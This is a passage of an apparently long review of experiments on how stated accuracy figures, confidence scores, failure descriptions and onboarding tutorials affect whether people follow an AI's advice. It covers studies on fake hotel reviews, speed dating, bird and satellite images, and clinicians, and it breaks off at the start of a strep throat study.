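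The advice can help only if people remember it. Nearly half of those surveyed did not mention it despite the weekly summaries, and one found the materials hard to absorb before seeing the assistant in use. Cai and colleagues suggest building reminders into pathologists' normal work. For example, the software could show the advice whenever the AI assigns a case to group 1. They also recommend adding such advice to model cards, the documents in which developers publish an AI model's metrics. To test whether the advice helps, researchers would have to give pathologists the same assistant, randomly assign them different information about it, and compare how often each group follows the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

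## Experiments that vary the accuracy figure

Several teams have run randomised experiments like this with accuracy figures, but with members of the public rather than pathologists. Participants all get the same advice from an AI, but read different information about its accuracy. When people follow the AI more often after reading a higher figure, few of the experiments can show whether they do so in the cases where its advice is correct.

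### Fake hotel reviews and a claimed accuracy of 50 per cent

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked American online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other online workers had written the fake ones. The AI was right on 87 per cent of the 320 test reviews. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who practised on three reviews and then judged 20 more. They earned an extra 2 cents for each correct answer.

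| What participants saw with each review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap of the words that influenced it | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is about 87 per cent accurate | 74.6% |

Without the AI, participants did no better than guessing. Seeing its predictions made them more accurate, and reading that it was 87 per cent accurate improved their accuracy further. Even then, they would have been more accurate if they had copied every prediction.

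In other versions, the AI's predictions stayed the same but its stated accuracy was 70, 60 or 50 per cent. People followed the AI slightly less often as the figure fell. But those who read "50%", which is no better than a coin toss when there are only two possible answers, still followed it significantly more often than those who read no figure.

Perhaps any detail about a system makes it seem more credible. Lai and Tan also tried highlighting random words, which gave participants no information about the AI. This also led participants to follow the AI more often than when they saw the prediction alone. They agreed with 73.4 per cent of its predictions, compared with 78.7 per cent when they saw the real heatmap.

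One group saw the 50 per cent figure followed by the words "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". They agreed with the AI about 10 per cent less than people who saw only the percentage, and no longer differed significantly from those who saw no figure. This fits the evidence that people understand counts more easily than percentages. But the added words also repeated the figure, which may have made people pay more attention to it.

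People whose explanation put the AI's accuracy at 50 per cent did about as well as the group given no figure, who scored nearly 11 points higher than people without the AI. The explanation therefore did not make them treat the AI's answers as random. They may have had reason to doubt this figure, because they learned the right answers to the three practice reviews and could have seen the AI do well on them. Believing the figure would have hurt their results, since the AI was far more accurate than the explanation suggested.

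### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users who work with a system for longer can compare its stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Participants read about someone who had been on a speed date, including how that person rated their date's attractiveness, sincerity and intelligence. They predicted whether the person wanted a second date, saw the AI's prediction, and could then revise their own.

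The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read nothing about the AI's accuracy, and others read that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built a model that achieved each one on a separate set of 500 people. Participants judged 40 dates for which all four models made the same predictions. After the first 20, they saw their own score and the AI's score, which was always 80 per cent.

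Before they saw the scores, participants who had read a higher accuracy figure followed the AI more often. The table gives η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounts for.

| Measure | Before seeing the scores | After seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

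The effect was modest at first and very small afterwards. The main initial difference was between people who had read an accuracy figure of 90 or 95 per cent and everyone else. Those who read 60 or 70 per cent did not follow the AI significantly more often than those who read no figure. This conflicts with Lai and Tan's finding that even a low figure makes people follow an AI more. The results may differ because the speed-dating participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas Lai and Tan's participants saw its prediction together with the review.

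A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference. Yin and colleagues note that higher stakes, as in a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might matter.

After seeing the scores, people in all ten groups agreed with the AI more often, even those who had read that it was 95 per cent accurate and then saw it score only 80. If those people had been comparing the observed accuracy with the stated accuracy, their reliance should have fallen. Yin and colleagues think people compared the AI's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the AI on the first 20 dates. The researchers therefore suggest asking people to make some predictions alone before they use a system, to find out how good they are.

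The form of the feedback may also have mattered. Yin and colleagues mention earlier experiments by two teams in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed them. The speed-dating participants saw only a total and never learned which predictions were wrong. Because a total includes the AI's successes as well as its errors, it may damage trust less than a single memorable mistake.

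Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. In one, with 757 participants, the stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent, and the AI then scored 55 or 100 per cent on the first 20 dates. People who had read the 90 per cent figure continued to follow the AI more often if it scored 100 per cent, but the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect if it scored 55 per cent.

The other experiment, with 1,042 participants, used stated accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent and observed accuracies of 55, 80 and 100 per cent. All participants saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates, so the researchers could compare the groups directly. People followed the AI more often if it had done well on the first 20 dates, whichever figure they had read. The stated accuracy still affected how often people followed the AI, even among those who had seen it score only 55 per cent. The researchers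 suspect that this experiment detected an effect and the previous one did not because the gap between the two stated figures was wider.

### How much 20 cases can show

Whether people should abandon a stated accuracy figure after 20 cases depends on how far it differs from the accuracy they observe. An AI with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will get between 13 and 19 cases out of 20 right about 96 per cent of the time. A user could therefore observe an accuracy of 65 or 95 per cent without having good reason to doubt the stated 80.

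A larger gap between stated and observed accuracy is stronger evidence that the stated figure is wrong. If an AI's true accuracy is 90 per cent, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer out of 20 right is about 6 in 100,000. People who read that the AI was 90 per cent accurate and then saw it score 55 per cent had good reason to disregard the stated figure.

But a perfect score is equally strong evidence against a stated accuracy of 60 per cent, since an AI that accurate would get all 20 dates right only about 4 times in 100,000. People who had read that figure still followed the AI less often than those who had read 90. These calculations assume that the 20 dates were a fair sample of the AI's work. Participants who suspected that the first dates were unusually easy could reasonably have given the stated figure some weight. Those who had no such suspicion were too slow to abandon the low figure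 after the AI's perfect score.

Users can also learn a system's accuracy without reading a figure. Yin and colleagues describe studies by Yu and colleagues in which people looked for faulty products on an imaginary production line with help from an automated system. They got feedback as they worked, and their trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, although failures affected them more than successes. Nizri and colleagues describe a later study by Yu's team, in which trust tended to rise with experience if the system was at least 70 per cent accurate and to fall otherwise.

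Radiologists may not be able to learn this way, because they often do not find out whether the system was right. They may therefore rely on the stated accuracy for much longer than the participants in these experiments did.

### Adding a confidence score to each prediction

Users may also see a confidence score with each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 participants in eight groups. The stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent, and the AI correctly predicted 55 or 95 per cent of the first 20 dates. Four groups saw only confidence scores between 50 and 80 per cent, and the other four saw only scores between 80 and 100. Participants also estimated how likely each prediction was to be right.

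The table shows the effects after people had seen the AI's score on the first 20 dates. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Higher confidence scores | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
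| Agreement with the AI | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching and self-reported trust. Stated accuracy had a small effect. For example, among people whose AI would score 55 per cent, raising the stated accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent increased initial agreement by 2.9 percentage points and switching by 5.5. After people had seen the AI's score, a higher stated accuracy increased switching and self-reported trust only if that score was high.

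Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not reliably make people follow more predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have based their estimates on the confidence score because both used a scale from 0 to 1. Another possibility is that people switch to a prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so a moderate increase in belief often doesn't change their decision.

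These results seem to conflict with *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, in which people followed the AI more often when its confidence was high. But Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw only low confidence scores with people who saw only high ones. In the earlier experiment, each participant who saw scores saw the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent, and could use them to distinguish one prediction from another.

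The study's 72 participants used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 65 per cent of the time on their own, compared with 75 per cent for the AI. Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Showing the scores improved trust calibration but did not make final answers more accurate.

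The researchers think this was because the same cases were difficult for both people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was low, participants were even less accurate than it was, so overruling it did not help. When its confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already, so the scores could change few decisions. If participants had had information that the AI lacked, better calibration might have improved their decisions. With only nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement.

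The experiment included a simple test of whether people rely less on an AI when they know about one of its limitations. Half of the participants learned that their version of the AI did not consider marital status, the most informative item in the data, which the participants themselves could see. They relied on the AI about as often as the others did. This was sensible, since the omission reduced the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Because the effect was so small, the experiment cannot show whether people would respond to a limitation that mattered more.

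Accurate confidence scores do not always lead to the best decisions. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated scores can help people who would otherwise reject too much good advice, but would do harm if people already followed the AI too often.

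### Following more advice and following better advice

A higher accuracy figure can bring people's overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them recognise wrong advice. Lai and Tan's heatmap group shows how far results can improve with very little of this ability. Its members agreed with 78.7 per cent of the AI's predictions and answered 72.5 per cent of the reviews correctly. Let p be the share of correct predictions they followed and q the share of wrong ones. Because the AI was right on 87 per cent of reviews:

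0.87p + 0.13q = 0.787 (agreement)

0.87p + 0.13(1 − q) = 0.725 (correct answers)

The solution is p ≈ 0.79 and q ≈ 0.74, so they followed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Their accuracy was still 10.6 percentage points higher than that of people who saw only the predictions, mainly because they followed an AI that was much more accurate than they were.

There is slightly more evidence that the accuracy figure helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants who read that the AI was 87 per cent accurate followed its correct predictions significantly more often than its wrong ones (p < 0.001), but the difference was not significant among those who saw only the predictions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed these data and found a smaller discrimination loss, which also suggests that the figure helped.

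*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* interprets the same results less favourably. It concludes that the accuracy statement and the explanations did not help with calibration, because they made people accept more of the AI's predictions whether these were right or wrong. The two interpretations are compatible if the statement increased acceptance of both correct and wrong predictions, but more so for correct ones, since people would then have become somewhat better at choosing between them.

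The speed-dating experiments cannot show whether an accuracy figure helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice, because their main measures combine the two. Following the AI more often was also usually the right choice. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right on 62.8 per cent of the last 20 dates before they saw the AI's predictions, while the AI was right on 80 per cent. An accuracy figure may therefore be most useful to people who would otherwise ignore a good system or rely on a poor one.

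### Choosing between systems

Figures may be better suited to choosing a system than to judging its individual predictions. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 German-speaking participants to imagine running a company that needed software to recognise handwritten numbers. They compared two systems:

| System | "Test accuracy" | Validation accuracy |
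|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 80% |
| Second | 95% | 90% |

The researchers explained both measures and expected people to trust the second system more, because the first might have memorised its examples and would then do worse on new ones. Participants did rate the second system more favourably, by 0.58 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.70). Lay people can therefore draw a sensible conclusion from two accuracy figures, at least when the measures are explained.

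However, the labels may have confused participants. Machine-learning researchers normally use "training accuracy" for accuracy on the examples a system has learned from, as the paper does elsewhere, and "test accuracy" for accuracy on new examples. A participant who knew the usual meaning of "test accuracy" could reasonably have preferred the first system.

About half of the participants also saw a picture showing which numbers a system was unsure about. They were not significantly more satisfied with this explanation than the others were with figures alone. They distrusted it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The study collected only ratings, and participants did not have to decide whether to accept a system's answer.

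### Differences between people and between figures

People with less mathematical training may find it harder to use such figures. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) examined how knowledge of mathematics, logic and machine learning affects trust in an AI's recommendations. According to Rechkemmer and Yin, it found that people's ability to adjust their trust to an AI's confidence may depend on their skills in mathematics and logic. They also report that people sometimes followed wrong recommendations even when the performance information gave reason for caution.

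General education may be a poor measure of these skills, since a graduate may know little about probability and someone who left school early may use it every day. Yin and colleagues found no differences in trust by education, age or gender, and Lai and Tan saw no clear relation between education and success at spotting fake reviews. Neither result shows that people with little statistical training understood the accuracy figures as well as others did.

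The choice of figure may also matter. These experiments varied overall accuracy, but a clinician is more likely to see sensitivity, specificity or a predictive value. Yin and colleagues describe a survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz about four imaginary applications, including electricity monitoring and location tracking. People judging whether a system was good enough tended to give more weight to recall (sensitivity) than to precision (positive predictive value), although the balance varied between applications. Users who learned what kinds of error each system made could therefore judge two systems with the same overall accuracy differently.

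## Experiments that describe where a system fails

Some experimenters have told people which types of case an AI often gets wrong, or helped them work this out from examples, instead of giving only an overall accuracy figure. Cabrera and colleagues, who introduced the term "behaviour description", ran the most direct test of such descriptions. They argue that users need them because developers cannot always fix the failures they know about. New training data can be expensive, and retraining a model to fix one failure may cause others.

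### Warnings about hotel reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 American online workers and gave each of them 30 cases from one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake (as in Lai and Tan's study), sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying birds from ten species. One group worked without AI. A second group read that an AI was 90 per cent accurate, then saw its answer to each case. A third group did the same but also saw a description beside cases of two types on which the AI did badly. Each group had 25 people per task. The researchers later excluded 16 participants, most for failing an attention check.

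There was no real AI. The researchers fixed its answers in advance so that everyone would see the same number of errors.

| Cases | AI correct | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 without a description | 19 (95%) | Drawn from all reviews | Drawn from all classes | Drawn from all species |
| 5 with a description | 2 (40%) | Fewer than 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
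| 5 with a description | 1 (20%) | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The AI was therefore right on 22 of the 30 cases (73.3 per cent), well below the 90 per cent figure that participants had read.

The descriptions resembled "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" for reviews and "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time" for images. The experiment compares an overall figure with the same figure plus this case-specific information. Because the descriptions also contained numbers, it cannot show whether words work better than numbers.

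The software also displayed each description next to the case it applied to, so participants did not have to remember it or notice for themselves that a review was short or that a bird was a woodpecker. A radiologist who learns during onboarding that a system struggles with blurred scans has to remember this and notice when a scan is blurred.

Participants who had both the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people without AI in two of the three tasks, by about 14 percentage points for reviews (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 22) and 8 points for birds (0 to 16). In the satellite task, people without AI were already right about 90 per cent of the time, and the three conditions did not differ significantly.

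Comparing people who had the AI with descriptions to people who had the AI alone isolates the effect of the descriptions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups in any task. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but its results are not good evidence that descriptions raised overall accuracy.

The results for different types of case are more informative.

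| Task | Cases without a description | Cases with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Both AI groups better than people without AI | No significant differences |
| Satellite images | Both AI groups better than people without AI | No significant differences |
| Birds | Both AI groups better than people without AI | Woodpeckers: AI alone worse than either other group |

The descriptions helped most clearly in the woodpecker task. People without AI could often tell the two species apart, but those who saw only the AI's answers accepted many of its mistakes and did worse. Participants who also saw the description avoided this harm.

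The descriptions had no clear effect on how participants judged the reviews they applied to. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to overrule it. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on 20 per cent of reviews of some type, the opposite answer is right on the other 80 per cent. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and otherwise accepted it, would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87 per cent. Participants with descriptions scored lower than the AI's 73 per cent. The experiment did not include usage advice such as "choose the opposite answer", which would have made this reasoning unnecessary.

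In the satellite task, participants had little need of the descriptions because they could see many of the AI's errors for themselves.

Participants in the two AI groups also rated how helpful the AI was, how likely they were to use it again and how much they trusted it. The researchers had expected higher ratings from those who saw descriptions, but found no significant differences. The descriptions could still have worked, because a person who learns to trust the AI less on woodpeckers and more on other birds may give it the same overall rating as before.

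The experiment probably exaggerates how often descriptions would matter in daily use. The two weak types had an average accuracy of 30 per cent. If x is their share of all cases, an AI with 90 per cent overall accuracy must satisfy:

0.95(1 − x) + 0.30x = 0.90

This gives x ≈ 0.08. In the experiment, these types made up a third of the cases, because a session with realistic proportions would have been too long. A user of the real system would see them about a quarter as often, and so would have fewer chances to benefit from a description and to get used to it. Practice may matter, since participants with descriptions became more accurate over the 30 cases in the review and bird tasks.

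### What people make of cases without a description

According to Cabrera and colleagues, the more consistent benefit was that people who saw descriptions relied more on the AI when no description appeared. Their evidence for this is weak. On reviews without a description, accuracy was about 13 or 14 points higher with the AI alone than with no AI, and about 20 or 21 points higher when people had the AI and saw descriptions on other reviews. In the satellite task, the two improvements differed by only about one point. The researchers report no significant difference between the AI groups on cases without a description in any task, so the effect may be due to chance.

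This would be a reasonable response. If an AI is right on 90 per cent of all cases and does badly on a few types, it must be right on more than 90 per cent of the rest. Trusting it more on the rest improves calibration, provided the developer has found all the important failures. Suppose the developer of an X-ray system warns about blurred films but has never tested the system on children. A radiologist may take the lack of a warning about children as a sign that the system works well on them. The participants in this experiment did not face that risk, because the researchers had created the failures and described all of them.

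*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) examines what happens when a description leaves out problems that users later meet. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but its sensors fail in some situations. In a driving simulator, 51 people drove the same 56-kilometre motorway route three times over six weeks. Beforehand, one group read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred.

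Trust rose steadily in the group with the correct description. It started lower among drivers who expected the fictitious problems, but also rose steadily as those problems failed to appear. In the group whose description left out the real problems, trust fell over the three drives and did not recover. Failures may therefore damage trust less when people know about them in advance.

These drivers could see when the system failed. Radiologists often get no such feedback, so they could go on trusting an incomplete description for years.

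### Learning from examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants had to work out for themselves where an AI failed. Online workers read passages from Wikipedia and answered questions about them, either by writing their own answer or by pressing a button to let the AI answer. The researchers simulated the AI and divided the questions into 11 topics, such as football and music. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, so "good at music" could fully describe its behaviour on a topic.

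Fifty participants worked through nine teaching examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two related examples and a list of typical words from similar questions. They then wrote a lesson about when to use the AI. The test that followed had 15 questions, seven of which the AI would answer correctly. Participants could reread their lessons during the test but could not see the AI's answer before choosing to use it. Another 50 people received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

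The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. The AI alone scored 46.7.

| Group | All answers | Answers left to the AI | Participants' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Teaching, all 50 participants | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Teaching, right lessons (25) | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Teaching, wrong lessons (25) | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |

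Teaching did not raise the overall score. Participants who were taught did better on the questions they answered themselves but worse on those they left to the AI. The comparison slightly disadvantages the taught group, since the other group had more information during the test. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people who could see the AI's answer may have pressed the button when it matched their own, just to save effort.

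Of the 25 participants who drew the wrong lessons, 11 wrote something irrelevant. The other 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. The presentation of the examples also mattered. In a third group, which saw other examples and got less help in generalising from them, only 14 of 50 people found the right lessons.

The researchers could not assign people to understand the lessons, so part of the nine-point gap between those with right and wrong lessons may reflect more careful reading. More surprisingly, the right lessons did little to help people decide when to use the AI. Someone who pressed the button at random would score about 46.7 on average on those questions, while someone who used the AI only on its good topics would score 100. People with the right lessons scored 53.4. They had described the AI's failures correctly but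 often did not act on the description, even though the lessons were on the screen.

A few test questions came from topics that the teaching had not covered. Participants who had been taught used the AI for 47 per cent of these questions, compared with 43 per cent among those without teaching. Each figure had a margin of error of about 12 points, so the results do not show whether people assume the AI is safe to rely on for topics the teaching omits.

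### Giving people finished rules

In their 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the lessons participants wrote with rules from their algorithm, which finds groups of similar cases. Each rule recommended using or ignoring the AI on one group. To choose the groups, the algorithm needed records of people's decisions with and without the AI's help.

Each lesson began with an example from the group. Participants answered it, and could use the AI's answer, then learned whether they and the AI were each right. The software then showed them that the example belonged to a larger group, along with the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI on that group, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

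When people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, this onboarding raised their accuracy by 5.2 per cent compared with no onboarding. The researchers say that participants in all their studies saw the human-AI card. If that includes the people without onboarding, the improvement came from the lessons, not from the card's accuracy figures.

The same method failed on multiple-choice exam questions. The AI, OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, got 69 per cent of the questions right and explained each answer in one sentence. The researchers deliberately included subjects in which it was much better or worse than average. Even so, onboarding did not affect participants' performance, and showing them the recommendations without onboarding made it worse.

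Usage advice can do harm even when it is based on data about the strengths of both the people and the AI, as these recommendations did in one task. Like the advice Google gave pathologists about grade groups 1 and 2, they told people when to follow the AI. One possible reason for the harm is that a rule can be right for most questions in a group but wrong for the one on the screen. Another is that the explanations accompanying the AI's answers persuaded people more than the rules did. The results do not show which reason, if either, is correct.

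### Teaching people what the AI looks for

Some tutorials explain the patterns an AI uses rather than the cases on which it fails. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested several on the fake hotel reviews, in three experiments with 480 participants each. One was a list of guidelines from research papers, for example that fake reviews tend to use more emotional language, while genuine ones give more detail about features such as the location and the size of the bathroom. Others consisted of ten reviews with the influential words highlighted, and one combined examples with the guidelines.

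After a tutorial, participants judged 20 reviews without help from the AI. They were right about 60 per cent of the time whichever tutorial they had seen. Participants who saw the guidelines or a random selection of examples did significantly better than those who had no tutorial, but the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. The AI was right on 86 per cent of reviews, and only two of the 480 participants outperformed it on the reviews they judged.

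People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to their value. Ninety per cent of those who saw both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, a significantly higher share than among those who saw random examples, but they were no more accurate than that group.

In the second experiment, everyone had the combined tutorial, and most also had help while judging the reviews. Highlights that showed whether each word suggested a genuine or a fake review raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. Adding the AI's prediction, the guidelines and a statement that the AI was about 86 per cent accurate did not significantly improve accuracy further. Participants who had all this information would still have been much more accurate if they had copied the AI's predictions.

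We can learn little from these results about behaviour descriptions, because the tutorials never covered the AI's failures. The AI happened to have judged all ten selected reviews correctly. A participant could learn that the AI treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, but not when this causes mistakes. Lai and colleagues suggest that the tutorials failed to establish the right level of trust and that future ones should cover an AI's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

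A preliminary study with 16 engineering students gave the team some evidence about how to present descriptions. All eight who saw the guidelines remembered and used a few of them. The four who saw only the guidelines said there were too many to memorise and wanted to consult them during the task. Students who saw highlighted examples often memorised suspicious words without understanding them. One said they could not "find a rhyme or reason" for the AI's choices.

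The third experiment compared BERT, a complex language model, with the original AI, a simpler model which adds up a weight for each word. BERT was more accurate (91 per cent), but highlights from the simpler model helped people more. This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and predictable errors that Bansal and colleagues describe.

### When admitting a weakness raises or lowers trust

A developer can also warn users about a weakness without saying which cases it affects. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. An AI then gave its answer with a confidence score, and participants could change theirs. The AI was right on 70 per cent of the photographs, and people without help were right on about 65 per cent. Its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per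 cent depending on the group, which made it underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

The researchers ran two experiments with 126 people each. In the first, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. In the second, participants read whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, learned the right answer after each practice photograph, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. All participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added to their accuracy.

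| AI's average confidence | Noticed that it was miscalibrated, without and with support | Accuracy gained from advice without support | Accuracy gained from advice with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% and 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | Does not apply | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% and 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The extra information was very effective at making people aware of the problem, but it did not significantly improve their decisions. With the overconfident AI, the share of advice that participants adopted fell from 70 to 46 per cent. Misuse (adopting wrong advice) fell from 41 to 32 per cent, but disuse (rejecting correct advice) rose from 73 to 80 per cent, which largely offset the improvement.

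Participants also trusted the overconfident AI's predictions less, although it was just as accurate as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI by social rules and interpret overconfidence as arrogance. The wording of the message may also have contributed. It illustrated "overconfident" with an AI that claims 90 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time, which is twice the real gap. Participants who took the example literally would have corrected too much.

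Knowing that every score is about ten points too high does not show which answers are wrong. The study also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback. Because it compares two experiments rather than groups within one, differences between the participants may have affected the results.

In the skin cancer study by Ventura and colleagues, disclosing a weakness seems to have raised trust in the AI. Participants each rated the AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. Those who had learned that blurring or rotating a picture could greatly change the output gave the predictions an average trust rating of 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among those who had received the least information. The first group also estimated the predictions' accuracy to be about six points higher.

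It is doubtful that the warning caused this. The warned group had also seen one confident and one unconfident example prediction, while the group with the least information had seen no examples. A third group saw both kinds of example without the warning, so comparing it with the warned group isolates the warning's effect. The ratings of these two groups did not differ significantly, so participants may have responded to getting more information of any kind.

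Ventura and colleagues tested calibration by measuring how far the ratings were from six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each person saw. After they adjusted for differences between participants, the groups with the most and least information differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The researchers consider this partial support for disclosing limitations. Participants made no decisions about the lesions, so the study does not show whether anyone would have relied on the AI more appropriately.

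The researchers also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 lesions. The set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well trust matched the benchmarks, while the onboarding explained only another 3 per cent. Some of that 31 per cent must come from how the researchers calculated calibration, because several of the benchmarks varied with the set. If everyone gave a rating of 70, people whose set had an accuracy of 70 per cent would seem perfectly calibrated and people whose set had 90 per cent would not. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4 per cent of the variation and the onboarding a further 5.4 per cent.

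Calibration did not improve as participants saw more lesions. This is hardly surprising, because they never learned which predictions were right.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that explaining an error can raise trust too far. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of a military training area, with help from an automated detector. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless they had learned why it might err. Students who learned that, for example, a tree's shadow can resemble a human figure trusted and used the detector more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

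The explanation made the errors understandable but did not show how common they were. A developer who tells a radiologist "The system may mistake a skin fold for a collapsed lung" could have the same effect. The radiologist could better judge how much this should affect her trust if she also knew whether it happened in one film out of 200 or one out of five.

### Summaries written by language models

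Google's team found that writing descriptions by hand takes a lot of work, and researchers have begun using language models to write them. *Report Cards* (2024), by Yang, Cui and colleagues, describes a method for summarising what one language model does well and badly in a given subject. A second model reads a batch of questions with the first model's answers and drafts a summary, then revises it as it reads more batches.

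The researchers test whether such a summary is specific by giving a language model the summaries of two AI systems and some of their answers, and asking it to work out which system gave which answers. If the summaries are too general, the model can only guess. To test whether the summaries are faithful, the researchers have a language model compare systems using the summaries alone, and check whether the resulting ranking matches one based on the systems' answers. A summary can pass the second test and still be wrong about particular weaknesses, because a ranking depends only on which system is better overall.

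People also rated the summaries for clarity, relevance and informativeness. Such ratings do not show that readers can predict what a system will get wrong, and the tutorials for spotting fake reviews show that a favourable opinion does not guarantee better performance. A stronger test would give some people the summary and others the system's scores, then ask both groups which new questions the system would answer correctly.

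*EvalTree* (2025), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a method for finding a system's weaknesses from its results on individual test questions. The method sorts the questions into a tree of increasingly narrow skills, has a language model describe each skill, and picks out the branches on which the system does badly. Each description is linked to a set of test questions, so users can check the claimed weakness against a measured accuracy. The method is intended mainly for developers, who can use the results to choose new training data.

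Mozannar and colleagues tested the two steps of their algorithm separately, using cases in which they knew the right answer. To test the wording, they gave the language model sets of photographs that all contained the same object and asked for a one-word description. The model did better when it also saw photographs from outside the set, describing a set of apples as "apple" instead of "fruit". An overly broad description could lead a radiologist to distrust a system on all lung disease when it fails only on collapsed lungs.

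Finding the right cases was harder. The researchers simulated an AI and human users with known strengths and weaknesses, and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The algorithm scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road images, and other methods did little better or worse. The groups it finds can still be useful. A simulated user who followed ten of its rules made errors on 17.8 per cent of road images, compared with about 22 per cent for the AI alone. But a clear and specific description of where a system fails may only partly match its real failures.

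## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments on accuracy figures and behaviour descriptions were online workers or students with little at stake. Clinicians have years of training in the task, may already have a tool or laboratory test they trust, and can harm a patient by making a mistake. A few experiments have given clinicians information about an AI's performance, but their designs make it hard to tell what effect the information had.

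### Strep throat diagnosis with three kinds of support

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Participants read about eight patients with sore throats and saw a photograph of each throat. They decided whether each patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection, and whether to recommend supportive care, antibiotics or a laboratory test.

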